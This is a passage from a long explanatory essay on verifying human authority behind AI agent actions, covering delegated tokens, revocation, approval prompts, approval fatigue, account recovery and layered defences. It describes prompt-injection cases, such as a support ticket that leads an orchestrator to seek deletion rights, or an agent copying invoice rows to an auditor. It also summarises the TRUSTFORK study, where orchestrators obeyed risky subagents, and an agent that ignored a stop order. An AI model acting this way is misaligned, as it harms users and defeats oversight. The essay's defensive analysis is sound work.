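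The last claim depends on how well the face check resists forged video. It also matters who signs the approval. According to Biometric Update's *iProov’s experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*, HAPS attaches a provider's assertion of presence and approval to an action. iProov signs the credential in its own service, so the publishing service has to trust iProov's report about Dana. Somebody who compromised iProov could approve releases in her name. If Dana signs with her own passkey, the publishing service can check her approval directly, although it still has to trust the device that displayed the action.

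Other vendors have announced similar products that differ in which party starts the approval. With Nametag, the agent calls an approval tool before it deletes files or publishes code, and the owner confirms with a selfie. Nametag describes its code as a demonstration that is not ready for production. An agent that obeys a planted instruction might not call the tool. Trust Stamp's system for banks lets either the agent or the bank request approval, according to Biometric Update's *Trust Stamp adds biometric consent checks for AI agent transactions*. The bank's request protects the customer when a misled agent does not ask for approval.

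HYPR says its product, AgentPass, routes agents through a gateway that holds the credentials for the firm's tools and prompts a supervisor to approve sensitive operations with a passkey. An agent that bypasses the gateway has no credentials to use. Biometric Update's *Hypr and Proof bring human authorization controls to AI agent workflows* also covers Proof's protocol, x401, in which the receiving website requires evidence of approval. The website starts the check, but the agent presents the action to the user, so the user still needs a trusted screen that shows the terms before signing.

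For Dana's firm, the publishing service itself should hold the release, write the description and ask Dana to approve it. Because A then has no part in the approval, it can't skip the request or reword the description.

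## Authority passed from one instance to another

Dana can approve a release on her phone only if she is available. Suppose that at two o'clock she tells the orchestrator to publish release 4.2 by five, then boards a plane. The orchestrator, itself a model instance, orders A to publish. The publishing service has to verify that this order originated with Dana and that the orchestrator added nothing to it.

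### What each token has to contain

In a chain like this, each instance should get its own access token from the firm's sign-in server. The token has to show which instance is acting, on whose behalf, and its scope, which is the list of actions it may take.

Otsuka and colleagues describe how the OpenID Foundation's "on-behalf-of" flow handles a single step. An agent presents its own credential and the user's token to the server. The server then issues a new token with the user's identity in the `sub` (subject) field and the agent's in the `act` (actor) field. If that agent passes the work on, the next token should keep the user as its subject, list the new actor, and include a record of the previous one.

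The scope may shrink at each step but must never grow. If *S*ₖ is the set of actions permitted at step *k*, then

*S*ₖ₊₁ ⊆ *S*ₖ.

The same rule should apply to time limits, spending limits and the number of uses.

### A valid chain and a refused one

Suppose the file for release 4.2 is finished and has the hash *h*. A valid chain would work as follows.

1. Before boarding, Dana signs a grant with her passkey, and the server issues token 1 to the orchestrator.
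2. The orchestrator runs the tests and asks the server for a token that lets A publish the file. The server checks that token 1 includes this action and that the firm's rules allow A to publish. It then issues token 2, tied to A's private key.
3. A presents token 2 to the publishing service and signs the request. The service checks the token, the signature and the file's hash. It also checks that Dana may order releases and that nobody has already used her grant, then publishes the file.

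| | On whose behalf | Who is acting | Scope | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | Dana | The orchestrator | Test release 4.2, edit its notes, publish file *h* once | 17:00 |
| Token 2 | Dana | A, called by the orchestrator | Publish file *h* once | 16:30 |

Suppose the orchestrator reads in a support ticket that release 4.1 is dangerous and must be deleted. It requests a token that lets A publish file *h* and delete release 4.1. The request comes from the orchestrator, and A is the right instance. But token 1 doesn't include deletion, so the requested scope is not a subset of token 1's, and the server must refuse.

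The server could issue a token for the permitted half of the request, but refusing the whole request is safer because the attempt suggests that something has misled the orchestrator. SpruceID, an identity software company, recommended to NIST that a request beyond an agent's current grants go to a human or another authorised agent. At Dana's firm, it must go to a person who is allowed to order deletions.

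### Where narrowing falls short

The subset check is easy here because one server issued both tokens and uses the same words for the same actions. Otsuka and colleagues point out that services in different organisations have no shared vocabulary for comparing scopes. If one firm's token permits "manage releases" and the next firm's permits "publish and withdraw", software can't tell whether the scope has narrowed. As of April 2026, the researchers knew of no deployed protocol that could prove which person had authorised a particular action three or four steps down a chain. One proposed remedy is for each agent to sign a record of the party that instructed it and the party it instructs.

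Checking each token separately also misses spending on other branches. Suppose Dana lets the orchestrator spend €1,000, and it gives A and a third instance, C, a limit of €1,000 each. Neither limit exceeds Dana's, but together A and C can spend €2,000. The payment service therefore has to keep one running total for Dana's original grant, and every token has to include that grant's identifier.

A series of individually authorised steps may also produce an outcome that no single decision approved, as Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) warn in *Who Governs the Machine?* For example, if one instance is allowed to read the customer list and another is allowed to send email, together they can leak the list. Narrowing doesn't prevent this if Dana's own grant included both permissions.

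The chain of authority can also break at the last step, when the agent calls a tool. According to Otsuka and colleagues, an agent that signs in to a Model Context Protocol server gains access to every tool on it, and the agent's tool calls contain no verifiable link to the consent behind them. If Dana's firm offers its publishing service through such a server, the service still has to check token 2 itself.

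### Impersonation, delegation and shared keys

Dana could avoid most of this work by giving the orchestrator her session token to pass on to A. That would be impersonation, because the service would receive a request that looks like Dana's own. In delegation, the request identifies Dana and A separately, which matters most when someone later has to trace what went wrong.

| What A presents | What the service can record | Who loses access when the firm cancels it |
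|---|---|---|
| Dana's own token | Dana published release 4.2 | Dana and every agent using her token |
| An API key that A, B and the orchestrator share | Somebody with the key published release 4.2 | All three instances |
| A delegated token tied to A's key | A published release 4.2 for Dana, on the orchestrator's instruction | Only A |

With a shared API key, impersonation and delegation are indistinguishable because the service can't identify either the person or the instance. Adding "for Dana" to a request doesn't solve this, since either A or B could add it.

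Agents often impersonate their users by default. NIST describes developers who run agents under their own accounts on their own computers. The agent then has all of the developer's permissions, and the logs record its actions as the developer's.

The most widely quoted figures on shared keys, including the 21.9% and 45.6% in Otsuka and colleagues' report, come from a survey by Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents. Otsuka and colleagues report that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, and they count the 45.6% among the rest. But Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) describes the 45.6% as the share that depend on shared keys when agents authenticate to each other. A team could do that and still give its agents separate identities for other purposes, so the two groups may overlap.

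In another figure attributed to the same survey, only 24.4% of organisations reported full visibility into which agents communicate with each other. A post by The Nexus Guard, *45.6% of AI Agents Share Credentials. Only 21.9% Have Their Own Identity*, gives the sample as more than 900 people and reports that 25.5% of deployed agents can create and instruct other agents. It attributes the numbers to a different company's report, so readers could easily mistake one vendor's survey for several independent ones.

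A separate survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, had similar results. Agents most commonly authenticated with static API keys, usernames and passwords, and shared service accounts. Only 21% of organisations kept a real-time register of their agents. Both surveys rely on self-reported data, but it seems safe to conclude that shared credentials are common.

### TRUSTFORK

Proper tokens establish who sent a message, but the instance that receives it may still trust the sender too much. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* with TRUSTFORK, a benchmark they released that September.

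In each task, an orchestrator assigned work to four subagents. One had a private, risky goal, such as following a planted instruction, while the other three served the user. The orchestrator couldn't change any files, so it had to choose which subagents to trust with the work. It saw a label for each one, such as the subagent's model, its price tier or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. Some labels were false.

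In one run, the user asked for more disk space, and the installed cleaning program was designed to delete every cache directory. The model family labels were reversed, so the orchestrator let a subagent falsely labelled as being from its own model family run the program, while the subagent that was actually from its family only inspected the script. Another subagent checked the result after the files had been deleted.

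The researchers tested a larger and a smaller model from each of four families: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and 4.7, and MiniMax M3 and M2.5. They ran all eight as orchestrators in the agent software OpenCode, and four in each of two alternatives, OpenClaw and Pi. The resulting 16 systems produced 27,826 valid runs on 1,890 tasks.

When another subagent contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still adopted the risky advice or let the risky subagent carry out the work in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. Individual systems ranged from 48.0% to 100%. These rates cover only runs that contained a contradiction, which most runs did not. The study lists only 760 runs in which the risky subagent kept its authority after being contradicted, so the rate for a single system may rest on few cases. A language model scored the runs, and it agreed well but not perfectly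 with human experts on 96 of them.

The orchestrator also obtained the risky subagent's response more often when the family labels were reversed, in 74.6% of tasks compared with 25.9% when they were truthful. The share of tasks in which that response decided the outcome rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Some of these increases may not come from the labels, because in the examples Mao and colleagues give, the set of models behind the subagents changes along with the label.

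The obvious remedy is to prove that the labels are true. The researchers tried this and two other defences with MiniMax M3 as the orchestrator. The table shows the scores for harm to the final workspace, where higher is worse.

| Agent software | No defence | Labels hidden | Labels attested | Forced check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
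| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Harm rose in all three settings when the labels were attested. Mao and colleagues explain that attestation keeps the labels and makes them more credible, including the risky subagent's. A subagent can be the model it claims to be and still have a bad goal.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The test covered one orchestrator, and the increase under OpenClaw was only 0.2 points. Under Pi, attestation improved six of the other seven measures. The researchers consider hiding the labels the most consistent defence because it improved 20 of 24 results, but it slightly increased final harm in two of the three settings.

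The timing of the correction made a larger difference. When the orchestrator heard from all four subagents and received contradicting evidence, the risk still spread in 13.4% of the runs it corrected before the first action and 56.5% of those it corrected afterwards.

### Knowing who speaks and having reason to obey

TRUSTFORK shows why a proven identity shouldn't count as a reason to obey. It doesn't show that authenticating instances is harmful, because its attested labels identified models, whereas the publishing service needs to identify one instance.

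When the orchestrator sends A the signed message "publish release 4.2", A must base its decision to obey on Dana's grant, not on the signature. A may carry out any order the grant covers, even if the orchestrator is a cheap model from an unknown company.

Advice also needs evidence that it is correct. Suppose B sends A a signed message saying that release 4.2 passed its tests. A can be sure that B wrote it, but B might have tested the wrong file or obeyed a planted instruction. To rely on the claim, A needs the test results for file *h*, preferably from a program that no model instance can alter.

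The firm can keep these questions apart by leaving identity checks to ordinary software. The publishing service uses A's identity to look up what A may do. The firm doesn't need to tell the models that a message is "verified", and doing so may backfire. In Leong's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 ignored every forged order but often obeyed an attacker's request in a record labelled as verified.

### Cancelling authority after a move, a fork or a theft

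Revocation means cancelling a credential before it expires. How much the firm has to cancel depends on what happened to the instance.

| What happened to A | What the firm must cancel | Before A may publish again |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster moved A to another machine | The old process's certificate, key and tokens | The new process proves its identity and gets its own key. Dana's grant can stand. |
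| A restored snapshot left two copies | The shared key, every token tied to it, and tokens that A obtained for other instances | The firm chooses one copy, stops the other, and issues new credentials. |
| Somebody stole A's memory and key | All of the above, plus any API keys, open sessions and vault handles that A could use | The firm finds out what the thief did, and Dana gives a new grant. |

If somebody steals the orchestrator, the firm must also cancel the tokens the orchestrator obtained for A and every other subagent. If each token includes the identifier of Dana's original grant, the firm can cancel everything that descends from that grant at once.

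Cancelled tokens don't always stop working immediately. Many are self-contained, so a service can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued them. If A's token expires at 17:00 and the firm discovers a theft and cancels the token at 16:10, a service that makes only those two checks will still accept it until 17:00.

| How the publishing service checks | When the stolen token stops working |
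|---|---|
| Signature and expiry time only | 17:00 |
| Asks the sign-in server, then reuses the answer for up to five minutes | By 16:15 |
| Receives a notice of the cancellation | When the notice arrives |
| Asks the sign-in server at every request | 16:10 |

The Continuous Access Evaluation Protocol is a standard for the third method. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the sign-in server notifies subscribed services as soon as it withdraws access. A service that hasn't subscribed gets no notice, and a lost connection could delay notices to those that have. For a firm that publishes every two weeks, checking with the server at every request is simpler and adds almost no overhead.

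With a token vault, the firm can cancel A's handle at once, but any short-lived token the vault has already issued may still work until it expires.

Long chains can extend these time limits. If every token lasts an hour, and each instance exchanges its token for a new one just before the old one expires, the last of *n* tokens expires almost *n* hours after Dana's grant. With three tokens, an order meant to last until three o'clock could still work shortly before five. The server should therefore never let a new token outlast the one it came from.

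Kurtz and Krawiecka recommend granting access only when a task needs it and revoking it automatically when the task ends. A would then have permission to publish only during a release, so somebody who stole its credentials at another time could not use them to publish. NIST similarly notes that many organisations run short-lived agents without realising that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too.

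### Adapting old standards or building new ones

Some experts would verify authority passed between AI instances by adapting existing standards such as OAuth, SPIFFE and related protocols, while others think AI agents need new foundations.

NIST favours applying existing identity standards to agents, and a February 2026 concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a project to do so. Besides OAuth and SPIFFE, the paper listed OpenID Connect for sign-in, SCIM for creating and removing accounts across systems, and a standard for detailed access rules. It limited the project to agents within organisations, excluding those from untrusted outside sources. In a later blog post, NIST argued that sharing passwords, keeping keys for years and granting too much access are decades-old problems with known remedies. The post also pointed to newer extensions such as Transaction Tokens, which are meant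 to carry permissions along a chain of calls and narrow them at each step.

Otsuka and colleagues argue instead that agent identity needs a design from first principles, because agents can be copied, behave unpredictably and have no legal standing. They would replace the valid-or-revoked credential with a confidence score that falls when an agent's behaviour departs from what its operator declared. A commenter from the company Hushmesh gave a different reason for a new design under NIST's post. An agent depends on the administrators, keys and infrastructure of whoever runs it, and these dependencies accumulate when agents from several organisations work together. The commenter argued that only a new architecture would let a relying party verify them all.

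The case for new foundations is strongest between organisations, where no common format for delegation chains exists yet. It is weaker inside one firm, because SPIFFE already gives each running copy of an ordinary program its own certificate. A new identity system also would not show why a model gave an order, and Otsuka and colleagues themselves doubt that anyone can prove intent cryptographically. A confidence score might reveal a misled agent over time, but a single release can do the damage before the score falls.

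NIST received around 650 emailed responses to the concept paper, according to Biometric Update. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that opinion was divided but that the group in favour of adapting existing standards was larger. The responses came from people who chose to write, many of them presumably with products to sell, so they don't settle the technical question. NIST has also decided to cover consumers' agents as well as those inside organisations. Its cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

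The AIMS draft, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), combines SPIFFE certificates with signed request tokens. It describes how to apply or extend existing standards and proposes no new protocols. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed its first version in March 2026. By September, a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force had adopted the draft and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means the group has agreed to work on the text, but the draft is not yet a standard and the group can still change any part of it.

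Individual Internet-Drafts have even less standing, because anyone can submit one and the task force endorses none of them. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also proposes separate identities for agents, and it expires on 1 September 2026. Dana's firm can borrow ideas from these drafts, but it should build token exchange, short expiry times and per-process certificates on the published standards, which other software already supports.

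## Combining checks: error rates, fatigue and recovery

Dana's publishing service can now check A's key, an attestation report, the grant behind a request, and Dana's approval of the exact command. An extra check adds much protection only if it fails for different reasons than the others. Each check also sometimes rejects a genuine command, and someone has to restore access when people lose a key.

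### Shared causes of failure

Suppose an impostor gets past one check 1 time in 100 and past a second check 1 time in 1,000. (These rates are illustrative, as are the others in this section that have no source.) If the checks fail independently, the impostor gets past both

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

of the time. Now suppose both checks run on Dana's phone, and 1 time in 500 the attacker controls the phone and can pass both. The rate becomes

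1/500 + 499/500 × 1/100,000 ≈ 1/500,

which is about 200 times higher. Strengthening either check hardly helps, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the phone. Moving the second check to a separate security key does help. An attacker who controls the phone still has to pass that check, and the combined rate falls to about 1 in 83,000.

Checks can also fail together for less obvious reasons. An emailed code and a password reset link both depend on Dana's inbox. An administrator who can edit the publishing service's list of approved keys can get past every check that uses the list. The firm should work out what each check depends on before counting two of them as separate.

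### Genuine orders that fail

Requiring every check to pass also makes wrong refusals more common. If three independent checks each refuse 2% of genuine orders, together they refuse 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%. A firm with 26 releases a year would have one or two wrongly refused. A team that gives 100 high-risk commands a day would have about six refused and would probably start looking for a way around the checks.

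Real rates can be higher. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed nine months of login records from 2,559 people at the University of California, Irvine, nearly all of them students. They signed in with a password and then usually approved a prompt in the Duo app. The second step failed in 4.35% of cases, although some of these failures may have been correct refusals of someone with a stolen password. Three independent checks with that failure rate would together refuse 12.5% of orders. Answering a prompt took 7.8 seconds on average, excluding the slowest 5%. In a survey of 57 users, Duo scored 70 out of 100 for usability, which counts as good, but most found it annoying.

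Security keys resist fake sign-in pages better than such prompts, but people have had more trouble using them. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (Amft, Krause and colleagues, 2023) summarises the older research. Reynolds and colleagues found severe usability problems in 2018, especially during setup, and Reese and colleagues confirmed this a year later in a study of five sign-in methods with 72 participants. Farke and colleagues followed a small company in 2020 whose employees considered the keys usable but stopped using them, partly because of concerns about slow logins and missing browser support. Browsers support security keys much better now, so these results may overstate how hard the keys are to use today.

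### One approver or several

Suppose each person who can approve a release wrongly approves 10% of bad requests and is available 90% of the time.

| Rule | Bad requests approved | Time when approval is possible |
|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 90% |
| Two of two | 1% | 81% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |

For two of three, a bad request gets through if exactly two people err or all three do:

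3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

The same formula with 0.9 and 0.1 swapped gives the availability. Requiring two of three approvers looks like the best choice for Dana's firm, because it is more available than a single approver and lets through roughly a quarter as many bad requests.

This assumes that the approvers make their mistakes independently. They won't if they all read the same summary and A wrote it. Suppose the summary hides the fault in 8% of bad requests so well that everybody approves. In the other 92%, each person errs independently about 2.2% of the time. Each approver still has an error rate of 10%, but two of two now wrongly approve

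0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022² ≈ 8%

of bad requests, and two of three do about equally badly. Giving the approvers separate phones and security keys doesn't change this, because the shared cause is the text.

An independent check needs evidence that A did not write. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where even a correct description of the command isn't enough. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, and the problem shows up only in the file's history.

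Hossain and colleagues built a recorder that logs the agent's actual tool calls and tracks which files came from which data. They then had 80 unpaid volunteers each use one of four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which were bad.

| What the reviewer saw | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
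| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined effect stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More evidence appears to help in the first three rows. The gain from reorganising the evidence is uncertain because the interval for the adjusted difference between the last two displays, 7.9 percentage points, included zero. Reviewers may also do worse in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of all requests are bad.

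If two reviewers with these error rates erred independently, both would approve about 30% of bad requests with the short description and 6% with the linked evidence. But the recorder can also cause reviewers to make the same mistake. In a separate test it detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and any number of approvers could miss the rest because they would not see the evidence.

Approvers can also share a motive. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that people who review an agent's output not benefit from its approval. Dana wants release 4.2 out by five o'clock, so at least one approver should come from outside her team.

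### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a test of how well people review an agent's commands. In the test, 1,053 paid testers worked with Anthropic's coding agent, and each session included one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

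Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in a test environment, where none of their own code was at risk. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to look dangerous.

The published counts also show that a tired reviewer may add little to another check. The classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, so combining the two checks would have reduced the misses only to 110. The testers would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's, but some commands apparently looked harmless to both.

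Outside the laboratory, the evidence is less direct. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents for public projects, made by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. From the first tenth of each person's reviews to the last, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The study did not measure code quality, so the agents may simply have improved. Yu and colleagues consider habituation more likely because the reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

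Asking for approval less often may not be enough to make people careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40.3% of the excessive ones. Another group first set rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, saw about 11 prompts instead of 18, and approved 66.8% of the excessive actions that reached them.

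That comparison needs care because the second group's "never" rules had already removed some requests, and Yan did not assign all of its members at random. Some of the excessive actions were also useful, such as buying $12 travel insurance, so approving them wasn't necessarily careless. Still, Yan's result suggests that a person who has already written a rule may relax when a prompt appears.

Some people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found problems with user review in 105 of 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, actions went ahead with automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models attention as a limited budget, so a guard that asks hundreds of times can do worse than one that asks five times. The model is not a study of people, but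 it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

Dana's firm publishes only every two weeks, an advantage it can protect by having software refuse anything outside the grant before a person sees it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone. The firm can also rotate approvers, as Yu and colleagues recommend, and watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. An occasional test request with the wrong file would measure vigilance more directly. Click counts would be a poor measure, since *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found through interviews that people can stay active in a conversation with an AI without thinking about its content.

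### Repeated push requests

Attackers also exploit prompts. Someone who has Dana's password can keep trying to sign in, sending an approval request to her phone each time, until she accepts one. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes attackers who generate hundreds of prompts in a short time.

Most successful attacks need far fewer requests. Cisco Talos' *How are attackers trying to bypass MFA?* reports on 15,000 such attacks between June 2023 and May 2024, of which users accepted 5%. Most users who accepted had received one to five requests, often at the hour they normally sign in, which looks more like inattention than exhaustion. Weinert (2022), in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, reported that about 1% of Microsoft's users accept a simple request on the first try.

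These rates matter more when any one of many people can approve a command. If an attacker has the passwords of ten approvers and each has a 5% chance of accepting, the probability that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If two of three approvers must accept, the probability is about 0.7%. Both figures assume that the approvers decide independently.

Number matching requires Dana to type a number from the sign-in screen into her phone. If a stranger tries to sign in, only the stranger sees the number. According to Weinert, number matching and extra details about the sign-in eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's tests with customers. Number matching protects Dana less well from A, which may control her browser and could read the number and send it to her with a plausible request to enter it.

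A second factor is still well worth having. The Microsoft study *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* found that multifactor authentication reduced the risk of compromise for commercial accounts by 99.22% overall and by 98.56% for those with leaked credentials.

### The weakest way back in

An attacker can choose the easiest route into an account. If the routes let an impostor in with probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, an attacker who tries only one has a success rate of

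max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).

Suppose Dana's security key admits an impostor 1 time in 100,000, but the help desk resets her account after a convincing phone call 1 time in 50. An impostor who makes such a call then has a 1 in 50 chance of getting in, and a better security key won't change that.

Amft and colleagues tested account recovery by opening accounts on 71 public websites, adding a second factor and then claiming to have lost their phone and wallet. They got back into 37 accounts (52%), and for 26 of those, access to the email inbox was enough. Four sites let them back in immediately without asking any questions. Two business services asked the account's owner to approve the reset. The researchers were the only users, so they approved their own request.

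They were also the real owners, but an intruder in the inbox could have sent the same messages. A firm's own help desk may be stricter than a website's, or easier to fool. Cisco Talos' incident responders have seen attackers persuade IT staff to add the attacker's device to an employee's account. For Dana, any reset by email would be a serious mistake, because A reads her inbox.

Her firm could handle lost keys as follows.

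1. Each approver enrols two device-bound keys and keeps the spare in another place.
2. If Dana loses one key, she or a colleague cancels it immediately. She signs in with the spare and enrols a replacement.
3. If she loses both, she appears in person, and two other approvers authorise her new key with their own. Nobody may approve their own reset, and the help desk can't override this rule.
4. The new key cannot approve releases for three days. Meanwhile the service alerts every approver on a device that A cannot reach.

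Three of the websites that Amft and colleagues tested used waiting periods of 3 to 14 days and warned the owner repeatedly. The wait disrupts Dana's firm little because her two colleagues can still approve releases together. The warnings have to be rare, though, so the firm should save them for new keys and resets. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), over 90% of participants did not want an alert at every login, and 15% expressed fatigue.

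### Emergency access

Under the two-of-three rule, release approval is unavailable 2.8% of the time, or about ten days a year. A new feature can usually wait, but if release 4.2 turns out to be leaking customers' data, the firm has to withdraw it at once.

An emergency account solves this, but it is also another route for an attacker. It should be able to withdraw a release, pause instances and revoke keys, but not to publish, delete files or enrol new approvers. Its private key should be on a security key in a safe that takes two people to open. A password in a shared document would be much worse, because A might find it. Every use should alert all the approvers, and the firm should practise the procedure now and then to make sure it works.

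### Approvers with disabilities

A check can refuse some people far more often than others. *Broken Access* (Akanda, Mahdad and Saxena, 2026) tested 12 sign-in methods with six screen readers, which read a screen aloud for blind and visually impaired people. The researchers converted the speech back into text and measured how closely it matched the original. The score was above 74% for ordinary articles, but for sign-in instructions it was below 50% in 22 of 33 combinations.

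No blind people took part, so the scores measure the screen readers' speech, not how often users fail. The researchers also found security problems. For example, the screen readers did not make phishing links recognisable, which could lead a user to give an attacker a one-time code.

For a blind approver, the publishing service should describe the release in a few short fields in a fixed order, since a 64-character hash is useless when read aloud. Someone who can't use a face check could use a security key with a PIN. The alternative has to be as strong as the check it replaces. If the firm let one person approve by phone instead, phone approval would become the easiest route for an attacker.

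### The privacy cost of hardware proof

Hardware evidence can reveal more than the firm needs to know. Ganesan acknowledges that different services can link an agent's attestations to the same hardware. Suppose Dana has a personal agent on her laptop that orders medicine from one website and posts under a pseudonym on another. If both sites receive evidence that leads back to the same chip, they could link the two accounts. Her passkeys don't have this problem, because each site gets a different key.

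Ganesan's partial remedy is to send a service only the assurance level, such as AL2, without the details of the chip. This conflicts with the defence against forged attestation, which requires a verifier to identify exactly which chips belong to the firm. Inside the firm, one verifier can check the chip's identifier and report to the other services only whether the machine passed. This doesn't work as well between unrelated parties, because each service then has to trust another party's verifier.

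Tsipursky advises firms to keep enough context in approval records to investigate mistakes without automatically storing raw biometric images. Measurements of how long each approver spends reading are also employee data, so the firm should decide in advance who may see them and for how long.

### Should a stop command need less proof?

Yan cites an incident in which a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Stricter identity checks on her order to stop would have made things worse.

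Whether to accept weaker proof depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose a missed stop costs €50,000 and a false stop costs €500. Three checks together refuse 5.9% of genuine stop orders, while a single check refuses 2%. Dropping two checks therefore saves an average of about €1,900 per genuine order, which is worthwhile if it causes fewer than about four extra false stops per genuine order. For a publish command, wrong acceptance is the worse mistake because it puts a bad program on customers' machines, while a wrong refusal only delays the release.

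Stopping can cause harm, though. If A is halfway through changing a database, an abrupt stop can leave the data damaged. An attacker could also stop an instance that watches for intruders. And "shut down" can mean more than a pause, as with Ash, the agent that deleted its own memory files at an impostor's request.

So less proof makes sense only for a narrow command that pauses A, blocks its credentials, and keeps its memory and files. At Dana's firm, any employee with an ordinary sign-in should be able to give this command, but a stranger using a support ticket should not. If no approver confirms the pause within an hour, it could end automatically, which would limit the harm from pranks. Ending the pause early, deleting anything, or changing A's instructions should require full proof. Security monitoring needs a stricter rule or a standby instance.

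The host, not the model, has to carry out the pause. Easy interruption also suits experienced users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that these users let agents act without approval more often, but also interrupt them more often.

### Six attacks and the layers that stop them

A layer that stops one attack may do nothing about another.

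| Attack | Layers that stop it | Layers that do not help | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | A signature on every request with A's device-bound key, and a fresh nonce | Dana's strong sign-in earlier that day | Malware on A's machine can ask the chip to sign |
| Copied weights | A separate key for each instance, enrolled by the firm | Hashes, fingerprints and watermarks of the model | The thief can still run the model elsewhere |
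| Injected prompt | A narrow grant, and approval of the exact command on a device A can't control | A's key and attestation, which are both genuine | Harmful actions within the grant, or ones that look fine to the approver |
| Relayed attestation | A report tied to the connection's key, and a list of the firm's own chips | A nonce or a valid manufacturer's certificate alone | Tampering by somebody with physical access to a listed machine |
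| Cloned voice | A security key, and a rule that no phone call can approve a command or reset a key | Voice matching | Staff who break the rule under pressure |
| Tired approver | Automatic refusal outside the grant, fewer requests, and a second approver with independent evidence | A fingerprint or a liveness check | A bad release that convinces both approvers |
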